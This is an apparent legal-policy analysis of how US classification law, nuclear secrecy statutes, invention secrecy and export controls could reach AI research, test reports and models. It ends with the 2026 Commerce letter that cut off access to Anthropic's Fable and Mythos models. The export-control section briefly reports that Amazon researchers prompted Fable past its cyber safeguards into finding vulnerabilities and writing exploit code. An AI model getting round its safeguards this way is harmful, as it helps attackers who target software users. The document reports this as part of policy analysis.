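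The testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), stopped issuing public reports in the same month. The administration later gave it a longer name that includes "Super Intelligence". The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the new order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarized the Journal's story. Concern was growing at the time that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to continue testing models internally and sharing results with other agencies.

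Senator Ted Budd objected on 26 June in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026). He supported the NSA's work on cybersecurity but asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research where possible. CAISI had published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026, and Budd argued that such findings help American businesses avoid unsafe products. His example weakens the case for a general pause, because an evaluation of a Chinese model that anyone can download reveals much less about American abilities than a report on an unreleased Anthropic model would.

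By November the reports still had not resumed. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics feared that the administration might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. None of these accounts mentions a decision to classify the reports.

### The test report

Of the four test items, the order clearly covers only the fourth, a federal report on an unreleased model. Suppose CAISI has tested a developer's model and found that it can break into a power company's network. In the report, the testers describe the model's overall score, the test questions, the instructions that produced the most dangerous behaviour, and some design details that the developer supplied in confidence.

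CAISI's employees wrote the report, so the government produced it. The Secretary of Commerce or an official with delegated authority may classify it as Secret. If it required Top Secret classification, the department would have to send it to an agency that can classify at that level. The subject requirement is also easy to meet, since the report concerns weaknesses in important infrastructure and a system's ability to exploit them.

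The damage varies across the report. The instructions that made the model attack a network would help an attacker who later obtained the model, and an official could easily describe that harm. The test questions may already be secret if CAISI took them from the NSA's classified process, and the testers must then copy the classification into their report even if nobody at Commerce has made a new classification decision. It is harder to see how anyone could use a bare statement that the model performed better than its predecessor. Officials would have to explain why that statement was damaging by itself or in combination with the rest of the report.

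When only a small part of a document is secret, Executive Order 13526 requires officials to put that part in a classified addendum whenever practicable, so the rest can circulate. For a report evaluating an AI model, a sensible approach would be to publish the model's general level of ability and the broad type of risk, and keep the test questions and attack instructions in the addendum. Officials may not classify the report to hide an administrative mistake, spare an agency or company embarrassment, or restrain competition. They therefore could not suppress a poor result to help an American company sell its model.

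The official must also decide when the secrecy will end. If no earlier date or event is suitable, the period is normally 10 years, and the official can extend it to 25 if the information is sensitive enough. For an AI model, an earlier event will often make more sense, such as the repair of the flaws the model exploited. Ten years would outlast the commercial life of almost any model, and other developers would probably have built far more capable ones long before then.

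The government may have to keep the company's design details confidential as trade secrets. The company can waive that duty because it exists for the company's protection, but it cannot waive classification, which protects the government's interest. If the testers combine the design details with their own secret findings, they may classify the combined passage, but this does not classify the original files on the company's computers.

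The company can therefore repeat the tests on its own model and publish what it finds, unless it has agreed not to, as long as it uses nothing classified that officials told it. Even if it reaches the same conclusion as CAISI, the government's report stays classified. The public could then read only the company's version and would have no independent check on whether the company had left something out.

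A company employee who lawfully holds the classified report can challenge its status through the agency, and a member of the public can request a declassification review. Either dispute can eventually reach the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which is outside the agency but within the executive branch. Its members come from the national security adviser's staff, the intelligence director's office, the National Archives, and the State, Defense and Justice Departments. An agency head who loses there can appeal to the President.

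Someone who requests the report under the Freedom of Information Act can challenge a refusal in court, where a judge can decide whether officials classified the report properly. If CAISI had withheld the report without classifying it, Commerce could still classify it after the request arrived. It would have to do so document by document, and the agency head, the deputy or the senior official for classification would have to take part in the decision or direct it. Until Commerce classifies the report, the Act's exemption for classified information does not apply, and the department needs another legal reason to refuse the request.

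## Statutes that make private research secret

Executive Order 13526 covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Two statutes go further and reach people who have never worked for the government. The Atomic Energy Act makes knowledge about nuclear weapons and nuclear fuel secret by definition. The Invention Secrecy Act lets officials order individual inventors to keep their inventions secret after they have applied for a patent. The Congressional Research Service (2003) lists both Acts, along with export controls, among the federal controls on privately generated scientific information. Congress has passed no equivalent statute for AI.

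### How the Atomic Energy Act defines its secrets

The Act, as published on GovInfo, defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" any of three subjects. The first is the design, making or use of atomic weapons. The second is how to produce what the Act calls special nuclear material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, and the third is how to get energy from it. Data leaves the category only when officials declassify it or move it to another one.

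The Atomic Energy Act defines an atomic weapon as a device that uses atomic energy and whose principal purpose is to serve as a weapon, a prototype or a test device. A missile that carries the warhead is not part of the weapon if the two can be separated. "Design" includes blueprints and the research data behind them, and research includes theoretical analysis, so a physicist can produce Restricted Data without building or testing anything.

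Read literally, the third subject covers the workings of an ordinary nuclear power station. Officials have narrowed it by declassifying most of what civilian industry needs. The Energy Department's rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), shows outsiders where the boundary lies more clearly than the statute does. It presumes that basic science, including mathematics and theoretical physics, is unclassified, as is most civilian reactor technology. It presumes that detailed designs of nuclear explosives and the critical steps in making nuclear material are Restricted Data.

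The rule gives officials more discretion than Quist thinks the Act allows. Because Restricted Data is born secret, Quist reads the Act as letting officials take information out of the category but not put it in. Under the rule, however, an official makes an "initial determination" about new information. The official must consider, among other things, whether experts already know the information and whether it would help an enemy or a terrorist build a weapon, and may not classify it if there is significant doubt about the need to do so. For information that private people generate without a government contract, only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy can decide, personally and in writing, and the department must then publish a notice that need not reveal any details.

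Under the rule, new information that meets the definition is presumed classified, so a private inventor has to treat the work as secret until officials decide. The Act does not forbid the research itself.

The inventor's procedural protection also depends on a rule that the Department of Energy can repeal. The department's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), issued in May, would have made the rule expire after five years unless the Secretary extended it. According to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), the department withdrew it on 9 July after adverse comments, but a companion proposal with the same goal remained open. If the classification rule lapsed, the statutory definition would still bind everyone, but inventors would lose the assurance that only the Secretary or the deputy can rule on their work.

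### Declassification and penalties

Restricted Data has no end date, unlike information classified under Executive Order 13526. The U.S. Code requires the Energy Department, which inherited the task from the Atomic Energy Commission, to continuously review the whole category and release whatever passes the "undue risk" test. The Defense Department must agree to the release of data that relates mainly to the military use of weapons, and the President decides if the two departments disagree. The two departments can also move such data into a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name, but which soldiers can see with an ordinary military clearance. Since 2013, the departments have also been able to move weapon-design information back into Restricted Data.

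Restricted Data remains classified after a leak, as information does under the executive order. Officials will consider declassifying it if the disclosure is authoritative enough, but until it is declassified, people with access to Restricted Data may not confirm or correct what has appeared in print. That makes sense for a bomb design, because an expert's correction could help an enemy more than the original leak.

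The Atomic Energy Act's criminal provisions apply to anyone who has Restricted Data, "lawfully or unlawfully". The penalties depend on the person's state of mind. Someone who discloses the data intending to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to a foreign nation can go to prison for life. Someone who lacks that intent but has reason to believe the data will be used for either purpose faces up to ten years in prison and a $50,000 fine. Acquiring the data with either intent also carries a possible life sentence.

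Another section, also on GovInfo, requires no expectation of harm but applies mainly to insiders. Present and former government employees, soldiers, contractors and licensees commit an offence if they knowingly give Restricted Data to someone who is not authorized to receive it. The maximum penalty is a fine of $12,500. The section covers outsiders only if they conspire to communicate or receive the data.

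If a physicist with no government ties invents a way to enrich uranium and explains it to a trusted American colleague, neither offence clearly applies, because the physicist is not an insider and has no reason to expect harm. Posting the same explanation online is much riskier. Engineers in a foreign weapons programme could read it, and a prosecutor would argue that the physicist had reason to believe a foreign nation would benefit.

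A provision published on GovInfo lets the Attorney General act before a disclosure happens, by asking a court for an order against anyone who is "about to engage" in a violation. According to Quist, the government has litigated against an uncooperative private party only once, in the 1979 case *United States v. Progressive*, over a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb.

### The few known uses against private work

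In most other cases the private party complied. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* for cuts to a forthcoming article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the mid-to-late 1960s the Commission asked four companies to stop their private research on enriching uranium with gas centrifuges, and they did. Quist adds that these companies had started with permits giving them access to government data, so their research, though privately funded, may have originated in government work.

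The best documented case is SILEX, a process that uses lasers to separate the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction from the more common one. The Australian company Silex Systems had been developing it since 1992, and the American company USEC bought rights to it in 1996. In June 2001 the Energy Department announced, in a notice on GovInfo, that the Secretary had classified certain elements of SILEX as privately generated Restricted Data. The notice did not identify the elements. An official told Secrecy News (2001), a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, that the classification process had been "non-adversarial" and that the owners would not contest the decision.

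SILEX is best described as the first publicly announced decision under the Energy Department's 1998 rule on classifying private information. It is often called the only time the government has used the Act to classify such information, a claim *Secrecy News* made and then had to correct. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, who directed the department's classification office, told *Secrecy News* that he knew offhand of at least one other case, involving a technology similar to atomic vapor laser isotope separation, another way of enriching uranium with lasers. He apparently gave no date, but the case probably came before SILEX, because the 1998 rule requires a public notice each time and Quist describes SILEX as the first case under it.

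Weston-Dawkes's predecessor, Bryan Siebert, recalled a third case, that of KMS Fusion, a private company that tried in the early 1970s to produce fusion energy by compressing fuel with lasers. Siebert believed that officials had treated some of its technology as classified. The GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 1978 that private money had paid for all of the company's work until it sought federal funds in 1974. KMS was not completely independent of the government, however. In an oral history at the American Institute of Physics, a physicist who advised KMS describes doing classified consulting for its parent company and going to the Commission's director of classification when they realized what they were seeing.

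The Commission also sought out private work. In 1972 it published a notice telling "any person" working on isotope separation to report as soon as they had demonstrated a process, so that it could give guidance on classification. This was practical because few people could separate isotopes. The work required laboratories, special equipment and uranium, and most of those doing it hoped for a government licence or customer.

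The government has repeatedly claimed power over private nuclear research. These cases are weak evidence that a court would uphold the claim against someone who resisted, because the owners of SILEX, the centrifuge companies and *Scientific American* all cooperated.

### Whether the Act already covers an AI model

None of the four test items concerns nuclear weapons or nuclear fuel, so the Act does not cover the training paper, the encryption proof or the model that breaks into networks. It would cover the federal test report only if the testers had recorded nuclear secrets in it, for example by quoting the model's answer to a question about warheads. A general model that can produce a weapon design on request is a harder case.

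In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson argue that such a model could already fall under the Act. An answer containing instructions for a nuclear bomb may well communicate Restricted Data, even if the model assembled it entirely from public sources. They also suggest that the weights of an openly released model might be born secret if the public can retrieve nuclear secrets from them. Perhaps only the answers would be secret for a closed model, whose developer can filter them.

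The statute solidly supports their view of the answers, since its definition covers "all data" on weapon design, whatever the source. A model that repeats a textbook account of fission still reveals nothing secret, because officials declassified that material long ago. Combining scattered public facts into a working design is different. In the *Progressive* case, the government argued that the danger lay in bringing certain concepts together for the first time, and the Energy Department's rule also provides for classifying compilations. Many answers fall between the textbook and the working design, and only a weapons expert could judge which they are closer to. A developer without cleared staff cannot tell an accurate design from a plausible mistake, and officials may refuse to say which it is.

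Whether the design is new also matters. If the model independently produces something already in a classified file, the information is Restricted Data before anyone sees the answer. If it produces a design that no government has, the department's rule appears to require a decision by the Secretary, who might not learn of the answer for months. *Secrecy News* drew this distinction between the *Progressive* article, which concerned existing secrets, and SILEX, which was a new invention.

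Data can be Restricted Data without a human author, but a crime needs an offender. The Act's definition of a "person" covers individuals, companies, institutions and governments and does not mention machines, so a prosecutor would have to charge the user who obtained the design, the developer who provided the service, or both. The user's purpose may be clear from the questions, but the developer may not know that the conversation took place.

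Zhang and Henderson think that a developer's warnings could establish that it had the necessary state of mind. They quote Anthropic's October 2024 statement that its models were substantially closer to posing real nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks. They also note that the judge in the *Progressive* case seemed to infer the publisher's "reason to believe" from the harmful content of the article. But that decision does not bind other courts, and a general warning about future models falls well short of reason to believe that particular data will be used to injure the United States. The argument would be much stronger if testers had shown the developer an accurate design and the developer had released the model anyway.

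The weights are the most difficult part. The criminal provisions cover any document, model, appliance or information "involving or incorporating Restricted Data". Congress presumably had physical models in mind in 1954, but a file of numbers is information, and a prosecutor could argue that it incorporates a design if a simple request gets the model to produce that design. Zhang and Henderson raise the possibility that only the weights attributable to the nuclear knowledge would be secret. But a model's knowledge is usually spread over many weights that also help it do other things, so it may not be possible to separate out the secret ones the way an official can mark one paragraph of a report secret and release the rest.

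A model may also work out a design from ordinary physics without having stored one. Zhang and Henderson report that in 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a bomb on paper from public information, and that the government classified his work. Nobody suggested that his ability to write the paper again made Phillips himself Restricted Data. If the ability to derive a design made a model's weights Restricted Data, every model good enough at physics and engineering would eventually qualify, including those that companies use to write software. Thousands of employees at AI companies would then need clearances to work with their own models.

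If filters determined whether weights were secret, the same file's classification would depend on whether its owner intended to publish it or keep it behind a filter. But the Act defines Restricted Data by its subject, not by how anyone plans to distribute it. Filters seem more relevant to whether a developer has communicated the data, or had reason to expect harm, than to whether the weights are secret.

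The Act therefore probably covers an accurate, detailed weapon design in a model's answer, and may let the government seek an order against releasing a model that readily gives one. The weights of a general model are probably not Restricted Data merely because the model can derive such a design. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and a process for evaluating models, because private conversations with officials might work for a few large laboratories but not for smaller developers. They also question whether restricting information is the right tool if an ordinary person can soon reconstruct the secrets with a model's help. Controls on plutonium and enriched uranium would still work in that case.

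### Invention secrecy, from filing to release

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers every field of technology, including AI, but only through the patent system. An inventor files an application with the Patent and Trademark Office that describes the invention in enough detail for a specialist to reproduce it. The office keeps the application confidential at first and normally publishes it after 18 months. Before publication, its staff screen it for subjects that might affect national security.

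When an application looks sensitive, the patent office lets defence agencies, including the Defense Department and the Energy Department, inspect it. If an agency concludes that disclosure would be "detrimental to the national security", it notifies the office, which must impose a secrecy order and withhold the patent. Where the government has a property interest in the invention, it is enough that disclosure "might" be detrimental.

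The order forbids the inventor to publish the invention or disclose it to anyone who did not already know about it, unless the office grants a permit. It lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it indefinitely, a year at a time, if an agency affirms that the national interest still requires secrecy. Orders last longer during a war or a declared national emergency. An inventor who knows of the order and wilfully discloses the invention faces up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and may also forfeit the patent.

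Release from a secrecy order usually depends on the agency that asked for it. When that agency decides secrecy is no longer necessary, the patent office can rescind the order and grant the patent. The inventor can ask the office to rescind the order earlier, appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, and claim compensation for losses.

A little over 6,000 secrecy orders were in force at the end of September 2022, up from about 5,800 five years earlier, according to counts the Patent and Trademark Office released to the Federation of American Scientists. Most were renewals. The office receives more than half a million applications a year, so very few inventors ever get an order, and many who do are working under military contracts and expect secrecy.

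Two of the best-known secrecy orders went to private cryptographers. In 1977, George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device, and Carl Nicolai, a Seattle inventor, applied with three partners for a patent on a voice scrambler for private conversations by radio or telephone. Both received secrecy orders in the spring of 1978 at the NSA's request. Davida's university objected publicly, and Nicolai took his complaint to the press. Officials withdrew Davida's order within about two months and Nicolai's that autumn.

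No court ruled on either order, so the episode left their legality unresolved. But it drew Congress's attention, and *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a House committee report, examined invention secrecy, public cryptography and Restricted Data together. Meanwhile, the NSA and academic cryptographers moved towards voluntary review.

Davida and Nicolai had both invented ways to protect messages. People who invent protective devices often apply for patents because they want to sell them. Someone who finds an attack has much less reason to seek a patent, and the mathematics of an attack would be hard to patent anyway, because American law does not allow patents on abstract ideas. The Act is therefore more likely to apply to a new cipher than to the encryption proof, although the proof is more dangerous.

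### Why a company can stay outside the Act

A secrecy order requires a patent application. If the company with the encryption proof never applies for a patent, the patent office has no proof to show other agencies. The company can then publish the proof or keep it as a trade secret without involving the Act. It cannot avoid the Act by filing in another country instead, because anyone who makes an invention in the United States needs a licence to file abroad unless they filed at home more than six months earlier.

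A developer who does not apply for a patent gives up the right to exclude others from using the invention for about 20 years. That right can be worth billions of dollars for a new drug, but it is often worth much less for an AI training method, because the method may be obsolete within two years and the owner would find it difficult to prove that a competitor had used it inside a private data centre.

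Even researchers who want a patent can usually publish first. The United States allows an inventor to apply up to a year after publishing, although many other countries do not. Researchers could also file an application for the training method on Monday and post the paper on Tuesday, because the Act does not forbid them to publish before an order arrives. Davida and Nicolai waited about six months for their orders, and by then other laboratories would be using the training method.

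Congress could close these gaps by requiring researchers to submit AI inventions even if they did not want patents. That would create compulsory pre-publication review, and Congress could no longer defend the law as a condition inventors accept in return for a patent.

### A copy of the atomic law for AI

A statute modelled on the Atomic Energy Act would avoid the patent loophole, because it would apply to information wherever it arose. Its drafters would have to decide what follows the words "all data concerning". If they chose "AI capability research", meaning research that makes models more capable, the category would be as broad as Mark and Scher's and would include work in statistics, chip design and software engineering. It would cover, for example, a method for removing duplicate pages from training text or a faster way to multiply matrices, since both make models better.

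The nuclear definition depends on specific devices and materials. A device is an atomic weapon only if its principal purpose is to serve as a weapon or help develop one, and special nuclear material is a short list of substances that inspectors can identify with instruments. A general AI model has no such principal purpose, since the same model drafts contracts, checks proofs and finds flaws in networks. A statute could instead cover only research on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. But the method in the training paper produces the same model with a tenth of the computing power, which would put many dangerous models below the threshold.

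Congress faced a milder version of this problem in 1946. According to Quist, the first draft of the Atomic Energy Act left basic scientific information free and restricted related technical information. The drafters found the line too hard to draw, so the final Act controlled both. Officials then spent decades declassifying what industry and science needed. The government could start with a broad category because the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, had produced most of the knowledge under military control. Private companies and universities produce most AI research, and a broad category would stop their work the day the law took effect.

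Nuclear weapons and AI also require different materials. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium take large, conspicuous plants to make, so keeping a bomb design secret only adds to an existing barrier. Training a frontier model also takes a large facility, a data centre full of specialized chips, but companies sell those chips commercially, and someone who obtains finished weights needs far less equipment to run them. A leak of weights is therefore more serious than a leak of most nuclear data. This supports guarding weights more than it supports classifying research on training, because someone who reads a paper on training still needs a data centre.

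The number of researchers may be the greatest practical obstacle to a similar statute for AI. For SILEX, the Secretary of Energy had to consider one process developed by two companies. NeurIPS, one of several large machine-learning conferences, received more than 20,000 papers in 2025. A Secretary could not personally review even the small fraction that improved frontier models, so Congress would have to let junior officials decide. Researchers would then lose the protection of a personal decision by the Secretary, which the Energy Department added in 1998 after public interest groups criticized the idea of privately generated Restricted Data.

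Much of the field is also public already. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, in 2017, and Chinese companies openly release models only months behind the best American ones. The Energy Department's rule avoids classifying what experts already know, and a similar rule for AI would exempt the foundations of the field. New results would be harder to exempt. The Atomic Energy Act also treats nuclear information from foreign countries as Restricted Data. If an AI statute copied it exactly, a training method in a new paper from Beijing could be secret in the United States while anyone in the world could download the paper, and American experts with clearances could not discuss whether the method worked.

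The penalties would also become harsher in practice, even if Congress copied them word for word. Anyone who openly publishes a better training method has reason to believe that some foreign nation will gain an advantage from it, since foreign companies and armies will read the paper too. The nuclear offence applies to few people because few people write about warhead design. Under a broad AI definition, researchers could face ten years in prison for ordinary publication.

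A narrower statute could name particular dangers instead of capability in general, as Mark and Scher advise. It might cover working attacks on encryption standards in current use, or detailed instructions for making a model break into power networks. These categories are much closer in specificity to "design of atomic weapons", and a researcher would usually know when a result qualified. The statute could also cover the weights in the open-release case, if Congress included tools as well as descriptions.

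In 1980 Congress added a narrow control to the Atomic Energy Act. It let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission restrict disclosure of how private companies protect nuclear material and vital equipment, even though this information is unclassified and usually does not belong to the government. Quist explains that the restriction applies only if disclosure is reasonably expected to do significant harm by making theft, diversion or sabotage significantly more likely. An AI version could cover the alarms, access controls and network plans that protect a laboratory's model weights. Few researchers would want to publish these details, and a company could comply without withholding any scientific results.

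## Export controls used in place of classification

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used an existing foreign trade law to put two of Anthropic's models out of use worldwide. Export controls govern what may leave the country, but they also restrict conversation inside it, because American law can treat telling a foreigner something as exporting it. A laboratory with staff from a dozen countries may need a licence to discuss controlled information in an open meeting.

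Unlike classification, export controls don't require anyone to mark the document, and Americans may share it with one another without a clearance. The recipient's nationality matters more than their need to know. A wilful violation can still bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, far more than the penalty for breaking a patent secrecy order.

### When telling someone counts as exporting

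The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. (The State Department controls weapons under the Arms Export Control Act.) The regulations define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use an item. The term covers the instructions for etching an advanced chip but not the etching machine.

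Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.15*, technology or source code is released to a foreign person when that person's inspection of an item "reveals" it, or when somebody conveys it to them in speech or writing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* treats such a release inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export, to the country where the person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. If a Chinese engineer on a work visa reads controlled chip-making instructions in California, her employer has exported them to China. American citizens, permanent residents and people with protected status, such as refugees, are exempt, as the bureau explains in *Deemed Exports*.

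BIS keeps a list of controlled items and the countries for which each needs a licence, and companies can send most other things to most places without one. BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that a particular export now needs a licence, usually because of who might use the item and for what. The letter applies only to that company and doesn't change the list. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. Commerce does not publish the letters, but they often precede a public rule.

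### Published work and the gap before publication

Two exclusions keep most academic science outside the regulations. One, in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, applies to unclassified technology or software that "has been made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination", including at open conferences or on public websites. SLAC's *Publicly Available*, a guide from the national laboratory at Stanford, adds that the exclusion covers submitting a manuscript, dataset or algorithm for publication. The main exceptions are some encryption software and computer files for making guns, which can remain controlled even after someone posts them.

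The other exclusion is for fundamental research. The Code of Federal Regulations' *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2023) excludes the results of such research if they are "intended to be published". The definition of fundamental research resembles the one in President Reagan's directive on university science and covers both basic and applied work. The doctoral student from abroad can therefore help write the training paper without anyone needing a licence.

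Under the two exclusions, an author may be free to publish information that a company could not share privately with a foreign employee. In guidance printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), Commerce told researchers that they needed no licence to send a paper to a foreign journal, because publication would make the results public. This applied even if the subject otherwise required a licence for every country except Canada. The answer would be different if an employer or sponsor had restricted publication.

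People who have published or plan to publish are therefore well protected, but people who haven't decided, such as the company with the encryption proof, are not. The control list includes systems for defeating cryptography and the technology needed to develop them, so the proof may well be controlled. While the proof remains private, the company could need a licence to show it to a foreign cryptographer on its own staff. Promising the NSA to withhold the proof would weaken the company's position, because it could no longer say that it intended to publish.

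The gap also matters for open weights, but only until the upload. Before then the weights are unpublished, and Commerce could send an "is informed" letter. Once anyone can download them freely, they are published and outside the regulations. It is unclear whether Commerce can require a licence for the upload itself. The 2001 guidance suggests it cannot, because the upload is what makes the weights public. But that guidance was about scientific papers, and the current wording covers what has already become available. Commerce also wrote both exclusions into its own regulations, so it could try to narrow them.

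### The weights rule that never took effect

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, Commerce issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put model weights on the control list for the first time. The rule required a licence to send the weights of the largest models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, to much of the world. It did not cover published weights, so a developer could have avoided the licence requirement by publishing them, even though this would have spread the model far more widely than sending it to one foreign customer.

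Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation". *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the administration's policy since then as non-enforcement. When Commerce wanted to restrict a particular model a year later, it had no working list entry for model weights and used a letter instead.

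### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the two share an underlying model. Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable into identifying software vulnerabilities, and in one case Fable wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

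On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report, the letter ordered the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence. The order included foreign nationals living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

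Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), which was written by lawyers who later represented a customer suing over the letter. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, even though the letter did not forbid it to serve Americans.

Lutnick gave two legal grounds. One was a provision of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. In the Reuters report *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), an export control expert said Commerce had never used this power before. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had first followed the Act's process for identifying such technologies, which involves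 other agencies and public notice. Representative Liccardo's office published their questions as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026).

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, partly answered the members at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said that other agencies had not formally reviewed the letter and that "is informed" letters do not require such review. Even if that is true of these letters in general, it doesn't explain why Commerce could also rely on the power over emerging technologies without the process the members described.

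The other ground was a regulation that lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter covered foreign nationals of every country, and that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. Commerce could reply that someone in a friendly country might pass access on. In *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), Semafor reported that officials were concerned that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That concern would support requiring a licence for that company, but it only weakly supports cutting off a Canadian office worker who uses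 Fable.

The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, said that the Amazon technique made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had found only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. It later reported that every other model it tested, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter. If the result is right, cutting off Fable and Mythos denied an enemy little that it couldn't get elsewhere, at least with the Amazon technique.

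Senior Anthropic staff met officials almost daily for two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Mythos for more than 100 American institutions listed in an annex, and for the foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks" (quoted in Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The exemption did not mention Fable, whose safeguards make it weaker than Mythos in practice.

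On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes his announcement that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for "the export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of either. Anthropic restored general access to Fable the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. It had also promised the government early access to future models that significantly advanced capabilities relevant to national security.

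Spencer Fane's lawyers report that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria and offered no hearing or appeal. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next laboratory cooperate with a supposedly voluntary review. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that BIS could restrict the spread of a model if its developer stayed outside the voluntary process, and that the industry now knew this. Lutnick never forbade Anthropic to publish a paper, but the episode gave every other developer a reason to consult the government before releasing anything similar.

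### Whether using a model releases it

Commerce did not publish a legal argument for treating access as an export. An argument that would support the letter runs as follows:

1. Fable and Mythos are technology or software that the regulations cover.
2. Someone who sends a prompt and reads the answer receives a release of the model.
3. A release to a foreign person is an export, even if the person is in the United States.
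4. Commerce may require a licence for that export.

The claim that the models are covered is plausible but new. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The definition of technology does mention "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and did not refer to AI. Technology must also be information needed for some other item, such as a weapon or a machine tool, and Lutnick did not identify one.

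*Harvard Law Review* raises the possibility that Anthropic could have replied that Fable was already published and so outside the regulations. This reply seems weak. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable, but none of them received the weights or could pass the model on, so Anthropic had hardly made it available without restriction. To rely on the exclusion for published material, the company would have had to argue that users had received the model, which would have contradicted any argument that no release had occurred because users never received it.

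The weakest step in the argument is the claim that using a model amounts to receiving a release of it. A Fable user gets answers, but never the weights, the architecture or the source code. When BIS rewrote its definitions in 2016, it explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release because it reveals nothing. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that letting people use software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred to them. The opinions were still on its website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. An agency can change its position, but companies had built international businesses on these opinions, and BIS gave no public explanation for departing from them.

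Commerce's best argument relies on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to an enormous number of questions. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this to its models. If enough answers let a rival reproduce much of what a model can do, then each answer reveals a little of the technology. The regulations on ordinary software make that argument harder. Programmers write source code, which a computer turns into object code that people generally cannot read. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source, yet the definition of a deemed export covers source code "but not object code". *Harvard Law Review* argues that if handing over object code is not a deemed export, it is hard to see why answering questions should be.

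The comparison is limited because the object-code exception applies only to foreigners inside the United States, and sending object code abroad is still an export. The exception also doesn't settle how the regulations treat someone who actually carries out a distillation campaign. It mainly shows that the drafters did not consider the possibility of reverse engineering enough to trigger export controls.

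In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreigners' remote access to controlled items. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the House thought the bill necessary because export controls had not traditionally applied to software used over the internet. Mayer Brown's lawyers draw the same inference. Courts usually give an unenacted bill little weight, since legislators may vote for one merely to remove doubt, but this inference matches what BIS itself had told companies since 2009.

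The remaining steps are easier to defend. The regulations have long covered deemed exports, and Congress appears to have accepted this when it passed the 2018 Act. Whether Commerce could require a licence for every foreigner in the world depends on the two grounds in the letter, both of which fit poorly.

### Weights, answers or access

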